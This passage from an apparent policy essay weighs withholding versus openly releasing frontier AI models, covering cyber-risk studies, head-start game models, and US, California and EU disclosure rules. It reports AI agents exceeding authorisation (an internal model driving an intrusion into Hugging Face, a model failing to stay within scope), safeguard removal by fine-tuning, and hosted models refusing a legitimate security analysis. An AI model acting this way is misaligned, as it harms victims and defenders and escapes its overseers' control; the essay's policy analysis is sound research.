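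Strategy still explains the sequence better. Zuckerberg announced his caution about nine months before Muse Spark came out, so he can't have based it on the finished model's test results. His 2025 argument also conflicts with his 2024 claim that openness made AI safer because more people could examine it and large organisations could restrain small ones. If that claim was true, he needed to explain why more powerful models would reverse it. He may sincerely have come to fear superintelligence, which is a legitimate reason to plan ahead, but that fear isn't evidence about the model Meta was about to withhold. His concern about competitors applied to that model immediately.

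"Broadly available" is also ambiguous. Meta could give billions of people access to a closed model through its apps, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and still decide what the model will do for them. More people would use AI, but they wouldn't have much more control over it. Muse Glimmer supports Zuckerberg's argument about power better than Muse Spark does, because people can keep a copy of Glimmer that Meta can't change.

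### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Microsoft's letter, dated 24 July 2026, arose from a dispute about Chinese models. Earlier that month, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and preserve America's lead. The letter, which never mentions China, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

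Its strongest point is that closed models aren't automatically safe, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders don't see. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its own models had hacked into Hugging Face. This is a reason not to trust closed developers blindly, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights of those two models would have been safer.

Many signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Forlini suggests that it may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, hoped that Chinese competition would push prices down. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers can run open models. These interests don't make the letter wrong, and some signatories, such as the research group EleutherAI, have long published open models themselves.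 But the number of signatories adds little to the argument when so many would benefit.

About 25 companies signed at first, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not (Park, *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*). OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026), and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. LeCun had accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of trying to regulate open models out of existence. Less than three years later, both companies publicly opposed such restrictions.

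The letter also required very little of its signatories, because it asks governments to leave open models alone and doesn't ask anyone to publish one. In September OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group, and Google held back Argon. Eight of the eleven companies and organisations that joined Anthropic as launch partners for Mythos Preview also signed, including Microsoft, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. They evidently saw no conflict between using a restricted model and defending open ones. There needn't be one, since a government can permit open-weight models in general while a developer withholds a particular model it considers dangerous.

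OpenAI had its own reason to oppose a ban. It had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Forlini suggests it may have worried that officials would decide which models anyone could offer. Greg Brockman, its president, avoided directly criticising the proposed ban but told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI's signature is therefore good evidence that it opposed restrictions on open models, but weak evidence that it thought openness was safer.

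Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the letter also defends distillation. It calls the technique a legitimate way to improve models and asks governments to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI's support for distillation is unexpected because the company had hidden o1's reasoning partly for competitive advantage. But the letter doesn't say whether breaking a company's terms of service is unlawful, so OpenAI could sign it alongside start-ups that might want to train on OpenAI's model outputs.

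## Whether withholding a model reduces the danger

Developers who restrict a model expect this to keep it from attackers, while advocates of openness expect attackers to find something just as good. Researchers have begun to test these predictions, mostly for hacking. Their evidence suggests that early access to Claude Mythos Preview helped large companies find flaws in their software, but nobody has yet shown that keeping the model from everyone else prevented attacks. Withholding a model also does much less to reduce the danger if its own developer can't control it.

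### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk, the harm its release adds, can be much smaller than the harm people do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools and would break into 1,050 if a new model came out. They might use the model in 400 of those break-ins because it is convenient, but its marginal risk is only the 50 additional ones. To show that a release would add harm, a developer has to show both that its model can carry out a break-in and that attackers couldn't do the same thing without it.

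*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the risk of an open-weight model.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
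6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that it didn't establish how much risk open models added. Researchers had often covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions, which explains some of their disagreements. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to users' ability to customise them and developers' very limited ability to monitor them.

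Under the framework, a developer can claim at most that withholding a model prevents the harm its release would have added, and only until attackers get a substitute.

### Open models as substitutes for Mythos Preview

The most direct way to measure the marginal risk of Mythos Preview is to see whether openly available models can reproduce its findings. AISLE's attempt with small open models tested only whether the models could recognise the flaws, but an attacker has to find the flaws first.

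A fairer test would give an open model the whole program with no hints and the same budget as Mythos, and count its false alarms. The model would have to be trained before Anthropic published the flaws, because a later model could have learned them from its training data. The test should also require a working exploit, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

Benchmarks provide some evidence on this question. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4. In a separate test on 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

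An attacker who wanted exploits in spring 2026 would therefore have gained something from Mythos. The gain was moderate over GPT-5.5, though OpenAI restricted risky uses of the public version, and larger over open-weight models, which anyone can run without such limits.

### What early access to Mythos changed

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, has tried to measure what Project Glasswing did for its members, using the number of software vulnerabilities each firm publicly disclosed per month. This number excludes flaws that firms are keeping to themselves until they have a fix, and it doesn't measure attacks.

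Mosk compared disclosures by 13 Glasswing members (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May) with those by 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join Glasswing at any point. The method compares how the two groups changed after April and assumes that, without Mythos, disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both.

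The estimates are in log points, so an estimate of 0.784, for example, means that there were e^0.784 ≈ 2.2 times as many disclosures as there would otherwise have been.

| Comparison | Estimate (log points) | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, against Chinese firms | 0.784 | 120% |
| The same, allowing for earlier access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |
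| A pretend launch in April 2025, against Chinese firms | −0.034 | None detectable |

The main estimate is about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, from a starting point of 29. Part of that difference comes from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had put on general sale in February but which the Chinese firms also lacked. When Mosk separates the two models, the effect of Mythos falls to about 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 158%. This figure is better for judging the restriction, since Anthropic never withheld Opus 4.6. It may still be too high, because Anthropic released several more models between April and September that Chinese firms also couldn't use.

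The 26 large non-Chinese firms could buy the same public models as the Glasswing members, so they are in some ways a closer comparison. But Mosk could follow them for only two months before Anthropic expanded the programme. The 26 firms may also include some of the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic admitted in April but did not name, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. After the launch it published 32, which is strong evidence that something changed inside these firms. But reports from outsiders also tripled, from about 18 a month to 54. Most of those outsiders presumably had no access to Mythos, so better public tools or greater interest in these firms' software must explain part of the rise.

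Some of the benefit may have reached firms without access. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Mosk thinks they moved to avoid competing with Mythos, although part of the decline at Glasswing firms may have begun before the launch.

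### Why the study doesn't show that attacks fell

The share of Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds compared with Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The lower share therefore doesn't show that the restriction made anyone safer. If firms disclose 600 flaws instead of 300 and attackers still exploit 6, the share halves only because firms disclosed more flaws.

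Mosk's abstract claims that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". But the body of the paper says only that attackers weren't using the extra flaws, and that this doesn't show defenders fixed them before attackers would have exploited them. The benefit may come later, because attackers had probably prepared before the launch most of the exploits they used between April and September. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

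Disclosing a flaw also protects nobody until users install the repair, and Mosk couldn't observe whether they did. Firms didn't become slower at fixing flaws others reported to them. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The real time may be much shorter, because disclosures sped up over the summer and some of the flaws were probably in other organisations' software. Even so, finding flaws was clearly not the slowest part of the work.

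The main limitation for the dispute over secrecy is that Mosk compares firms with and without access rather than a restricted release with an open one. An advocate of openness could cite the same results and ask why only a few firms should benefit. To justify the restriction, Anthropic would also need evidence that attackers with Mythos would have done more damage than the additional defenders could have prevented. Mosk's data can't provide that evidence because Anthropic never released the unrestricted model to everyone.

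### How long a head start defenders need

Researchers have no such experiment to study, so they have turned to mathematical models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both.

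The defender then races to patch software flaws before the attacker can exploit them. Each week, both attempt one step, and their chance of success depends on the AI model they have. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

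Landolt and colleagues estimate that in any week, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and, after finding one, a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. The average wait for each step is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success, so the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks on average. The table repeats this calculation with their estimates for each of the laboratory's choices, covering a single flaw and leaving out the attacker's shortcut.

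| The laboratory's choice | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Release Mythos to everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Give Mythos to the defender first; the attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Withhold Mythos from both, who use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender wins the race only when it has better access to the model than the attacker. A better model speeds up both players, but the defender has more steps to complete, so equal access leaves the attacker ahead. Withholding the model from everyone also leaves the attacker ahead. The game therefore supports programmes like Glasswing, but it gives a developer no reason to think that keeping a model entirely to itself protects other people's software.

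A longer head start prevents more damage, but the laboratory loses revenue each week that it can't sell the model widely. Balancing the two, Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. In their game, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 with immediate release to 0.27. Head starts also have some support from practice. They cite a report that Mozilla used early access to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

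The figure of 168 days is much less certain than the general idea. It applies to a game in which the software has two flaws. With one flaw, the best head start is 84 days, and real software has thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues also assumed the weekly penalty for delay, choosing it from the range where the length of the head start involves a trade-off. A higher penalty would make the best head start shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated the chances of success from test results.

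Some kind of head start remained the best choice in 95% of the simulations that varied those chances. But every simulation assumed that the attacker couldn't get an equally good model elsewhere, because the game leaves out rival laboratories and theft. The researchers say that the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration for the head start.

### Who has to wait

Commey drops the assumption that only the laboratory controls access. Restriction delays only people who can't get a similar model another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, distil the model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital probably can't do any of these. If so, restricting access may delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

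In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years. Commey assumes that the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, so 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one after a year. These waiting times are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The general result is that if skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction gives them more time with the technology.

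This doesn't mean the developer should publish the model. Unskilled wrongdoers have few substitutes for it, so nearly all the help it gave them would be help they couldn't get elsewhere. The developer also couldn't undo a release.

Giving chosen defenders the model first may avoid the problem, but only if they act quickly. Commey calculates the probability that a defender has its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model:

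probability = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*) × *t*))

Here *m* is the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, *s* is the rate per year at which skilled attackers find substitutes, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline rates (*m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95), a head start of 168 days succeeds about 58% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers (*m* = 0.5 and *s* = 4), a full year succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited head start does hardly any better. A developer that wants its restriction to work should therefore care as much about how fast its partners ship repairs as about how long the restriction lasts.

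Commey also compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. In the baseline, the head start ranks first, only slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and permanent control ranks third.

The ranking of the policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, the head start in 31% and permanent control in 18%. Permanent control's share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. The percentages are useful for showing which facts matter, such as how common unskilled misuse would be and how many defenders a release would reach, but they aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

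Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion shows how safeguards can delay a defender. Its security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The team then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive records inside the company.

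This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much delay they cause. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run locally.

### When a head start outlasts the developer's lead

How long attackers have to wait depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Commey, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months from tests it ran between January and September 2025.

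A head start of 168 days is about five and a half months, the middle of the newer range. If open-weight models take seven months to match Mythos Preview, they arrive about 45 days after the head start ends, and defenders get its full benefit. If they take four months, they arrive about 46 days before it ends. During those days, the developer would still be turning away legitimate users while a skilled attacker could download an equally good model.

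If rivals publish an equivalent model before a head start ends, flaws that defenders have already repaired stay repaired, but the rest of the head start protects only against people who can't get or run the new model. That protection may still be worth something, because large open-weight models are hard to run. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. But attackers can also rent access cheaply. The institute estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

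The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. The institute compared the release dates of models with similar test scores, and most of its evidence came from short tasks. It didn't measure how long a criminal group needs to turn a downloaded model into a working attack. Landolt and colleagues calculated what would be best for a laboratory with a particular cost of delay, assuming that no rival would catch up.

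Mythos may also have been harder to match than the models in the institute's comparison, since Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and got less than half its score on ExploitBench. But attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can steal or jailbreak a closed model, and the gap between open and closed models has been shrinking.

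Despite these problems, the comparison shows why a restriction needs a review date. Commey suggests that a developer reconsider its decision when new foreign weights appear, when the cost of running models falls sharply, or when its partners fail to deliver promised repairs. Outsiders could observe at least the first two. Anthropic named no such conditions for Mythos Preview.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

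Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access to open-weight models may increase danger by making AI use harder to supervise. People who can't use a model through a monitored channel will find another way to use AI, such as a foreign provider or a model on their own computer, where there may be nobody to notice misuse.

Gomes gives several examples. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. DeepSeek developed its R1 model despite American export controls on chips.

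These examples show that people get around restrictions when they can obtain the forbidden thing or a good substitute. An employee who ignores a company ban can use a chatbot that anyone can buy, and a smuggler can buy chips in a country where they are legal. The examples are weaker evidence about a withheld model like Mythos Preview, because an attacker has to steal it or get into an approved user's account. The argument becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up, because users whom the developer turns away can use those instead.

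Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own service for customising the model. The same method worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. So keeping the weights private doesn't by itself keep the safeguards in place. But a company can screen customers' training data or close the service, and it can't do either for a downloaded copy.

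Gomes objects mainly to restricting models without offering a supervised alternative. Gomes is especially concerned about poorer countries, many of which have no data centres with suitable chips, so organisations there must either send their data abroad or run small open models. With monitored and subsidised access, someone could check more of this activity. Gomes prefers to allow open weights and build checks into the chips, which could record and verify how people use them. This would take years to work well, because older chips without the checks would remain in use.

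Anthropic gave the organisations it admitted to Project Glasswing a supervised alternative. Everyone else who wanted a model with few limits on security work had the incentive Gomes describes.

### Losing control of an unreleased model

All of this concerns misuse by outsiders. A developer can also lose control of its own model, and withholding the model from the public only partly reduces that danger. Withholding it keeps it off customers' computers, limits the number of copies and makes it easier to switch them all off. It doesn't stop the model from doing damage during tests or while the company's own staff use it.

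The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of danger from a withheld model. Commey reports that OpenAI's August investigation identified IM1, a research model used only internally, as the main driver of the attack. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for hacking tests to learn what the model could do, and the agents worked together without authorisation. Withholding IM1 from customers couldn't have prevented any of this. Because of such tests, an unreleased model may operate under fewer restraints than a released one.

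Marginal risk works differently for loss of control than for misuse. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, attackers already have what they need, and releasing another adds little to the danger of misuse. But a rival's model doesn't make a developer's own model easier to control, so a company that can't control its model can't excuse itself by saying that others have built something similar.

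OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to this second danger. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision seems sincere, since OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue from a model it had planned to sell. It was also sensible, because customers would have connected the model to their own files and accounts, where an agent that exceeds its instructions can do a lot of damage.

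But OpenAI can shelve a model's public release and still use the model internally. If staff use it for programming or research, it could exceed its instructions on the systems the company uses to build its next models. To remove that danger, OpenAI would have to stop running the model or restrict what it can reach, and outsiders can't see whether the company has done either.

In November 2026, Mills reported staff concerns about unreleased models, but most readers can't check what anonymous employees say about models they have never seen. Anthropic's answer is more useful because the company concedes that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". That could also be an argument for selling the model, since a company that thinks secrecy offers little protection has less reason to give up the revenue.

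Keeping a model internal can also be profitable, because a company that uses its best model for its own research and shares it with no one gains an advantage over its rivals. Jeremy Howard made this objection to the limits on Claude Fable 5, and it would apply more strongly to a model that no outsider could use.

Secrecy also makes loss of control harder to detect from outside. The public learned about the July attack partly because an outside victim disclosed it. If the agents had only tampered with files inside OpenAI, the public would have depended on the company to notice and report the tampering. Customers and independent testers examine a released model and sometimes find problems that the developer missed or didn't mention, but only people the developer invites can examine an unreleased one.

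Outsiders face a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. To learn whether OpenAI fixed the model's fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, they would have to test both. OpenAI could let independent evaluators do that in confidence, and also examine its most powerful models before its own staff start using them. Neither step would give attackers access to a dangerous model, so the fear of misuse is no reason for OpenAI to refuse.

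## How governments and regulators have responded

A government that doubts a developer's safety justification can make the developer publish what it withholds or ask to see the material in private. Most safety reasons for secrecy are about keeping material from attackers, so they don't apply to government inspectors. Officials have tried both approaches. In June 2026, the US government also made its own security claim, without specific details, and caused Anthropic to take two models offline.

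### Waiting for evidence on open-weight models

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the study and received 332 public comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA recommended no restrictions. It thought the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

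NTIA used a demanding version of marginal risk. It counted a risk only if open-weight models increased it compared with closed models, with existing technology such as search engines, and with weights that people could already download. The last condition makes sense because no rule can recall a published model. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, since developers could reach a dangerous model through a series of small releases. NTIA partly addressed this by adding that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

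NTIA proposed monitoring instead of restrictions. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and decide in advance which responses to consider if a model crossed it. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The abilities of closed models are an early sign of what open ones will soon be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and to require them where it had the authority, which would mean more inspection for developers that kept their best models private.

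NTIA conceded that evidence of danger might appear only after developers had built or released a dangerous model, and that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Some of its findings soon became outdated. In 2024 it doubted that hackers would think it worth the time and money to add open models to their existing methods, which is much harder to believe since the tests of Mythos Preview. The runway for hacking is also short now, which the UK institute estimates at four to seven months. The monitoring plan has held up better because it specifies what officials should measure as models change.

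American policy has continued to favour open weights, though for different reasons. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that his July 2025 AI plan called for developers to make open models freely available worldwide, as part of a bid for American "global dominance".

On 2 June 2026 the US president signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an order setting up government reviews of advanced models. A developer may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, with protection for confidential information and intellectual property. A classified process measures models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

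*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials told companies in August that the reviews would exclude open-weight models. Tech Brew suggested that a safety review would achieve little if anyone could strip out the safeguards afterwards, and that the exemption might encourage American companies to compete with China's cheap open models. The first reason is weak because a review can measure a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards, and for open weights the only useful time to measure capabilities is before release. NTIA had made the same point about timing. The second reason may be a good economic one, but it doesn't bear on whether the models are safe.

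According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework for its AI reviews, and an open-weight model could still face review later if its abilities jumped. Xinhua also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that companies and officials may disagree about which models count as "state of the art". Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but the danger of publishing the rule for choosing which models to test is less clear.

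Chinese open-weight models have become the main target of security warnings. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report on American companies' use of them. In August, 60% of Americans' requests through the service OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report warned of growing security risks but added that ordinary security evaluations might not detect them. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy", and he is right, because a warning that no test could contradict gives a company nothing to act on. He considers lost competitiveness the bigger risk and prefers the report's proposal to support American open-weight models.

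Officials have not restricted the Chinese models so far. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they were considering a rule requiring American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use.

### California's rules on redaction

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows AI developers to withhold information for safety reasons. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

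These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require anyone to publish weights, training data or methods.

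A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can help with a difficult step in growing a virus. It could remove the name of the step from the published document on grounds of public safety. Readers would still learn that it had removed a detail of a biological test because the detail might help someone make a weapon. If the virus later caused an outbreak, investigators could seek the unredacted document.

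This improves on OpenAI's GPT-4 report. A developer that has to justify each redaction should have to say which reason applies, so critics can dispute the reasons separately.

The rule has gaps. Nobody approves redactions in advance, and the developer decides how much it can safely say about its reasons. The law also requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything or explaining the omission. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but proving that a summary misleads would usually require seeing the full assessment. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the largest companies.

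SB 53 also covers models that developers have not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the office learns about the assessments but outsiders can't read the summaries.

### Europe's separate audiences

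The EU AI Act requires AI companies to give different information to regulators, businesses and the public. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and test results. It must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

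Much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report therefore belongs in a file that European officials can request. The act requires them to keep the file confidential, including any trade secrets and source code, to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it when they no longer need it. These rules govern how officials handle the documents, so a developer can't cite confidentiality as a reason to withhold them.

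The act exempts some open-source models from the two sets of documents, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users, as Meta's licence for Llama 2 did. This discourages openwashing, because a company has to be fairly open to get the exemption.

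Access to a model's weights only partly replaces the documentation that the exemption waives, because weights don't reveal how the developer tested the model or what it found. The act doesn't extend the exemption to models that pose "systemic risk", where the missing information would matter most. It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. Developers of these models must provide full documentation even if anyone can download them. They must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

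| | What the public receives | What officials receive | Main protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments for released models | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Redactions that the developer must explain; exemption from public records law |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data | Technical documentation, on request | Officials' duty of confidentiality |
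| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing required | Early access to models, if the developer agrees | Nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms |

### What trade secret law is for

Trade secret law protects developers less than their language sometimes suggests. It protects a company from people who obtain its confidential information improperly, for example by bribing an employee or breaking a contract. American law covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rival can legally discover the same method independently. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court said the law's purposes were to maintain standards of commercial ethics and encourage invention.

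Telling an official about a training method in confidence threatens neither purpose, because the official won't sell a competing model. The EU's trade secrets directive doesn't affect rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

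Developers reasonably worry about leaks. Spies could steal the government's copy of their information, and officials sometimes leave to work for competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an agency that promised to keep a company's data secret and then disclosed it might owe the company compensation. But these are reasons to handle information carefully rather than withhold it. Because a leak of model weights would be disastrous, inspectors could examine the model on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy.

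Some information that companies call a trade secret may not be one. The result of a failed safety test, for example, can embarrass a company without being useful to a competitor. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite legal scholars who found that companies label embarrassing information a trade secret to stall demands for disclosure.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials and courts shouldn't accept such claims at face value. In their view, companies that make important decisions with algorithms are agents of the public, just as a manager is an agent of a firm's owners. An agent may use secrecy to hide poor work as well as to protect something valuable, and the owners can't tell which without looking. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a company's error rates to trigger further questions. For example, if a lender's software wrongly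 rejects far more applicants from one group than from another, the lender should have to justify keeping the software secret.

Their argument mainly concerns decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs, where people can count the mistakes. Nobody can do that in the same way for a model that might help build a weapon, so a regulator of frontier AI might instead use a serious incident or a failed outside test as the trigger. Their point about audiences applies more easily to frontier AI. The public, competitors and people who might abuse a system want different information for different purposes, so the danger of telling one group seldom justifies withholding information from everyone.

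### Audits, requests and embedded evaluators

Written reports still leave officials dependent on what a company chooses to write, so some governments want a way to check them. Illinois turned to audits in SB 315. The European Commission requested information from AI companies in 2026. A request under the AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, and the company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, through an API or deeper technical access, including access to source code.

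*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a serious audit would involve. Miles Brundage, who defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, now argues that outsiders should verify developers' safety claims. He and his colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are rightly confidential. They conclude that publishing more isn't enough, and that auditors need secure access to non-public information, including a model's inner workings, training records and interviews with staff.

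They suggest several ways to protect that information. A company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version. They also recommend that audits cover models the company uses only internally.

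Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and this matches the best current practice. The second level gives them more access to private information and a wider view of the company's risks, and the researchers want the leading developers to reach it soon. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. A developer's announcement that it has passed an audit may therefore show very little, depending on the level.

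An auditor that depends on a company for income also has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules against shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms, and new ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would benefit from more auditing, which is a reason to examine their proposal with some care. However, companies in many other industries already let auditors see confidential records.

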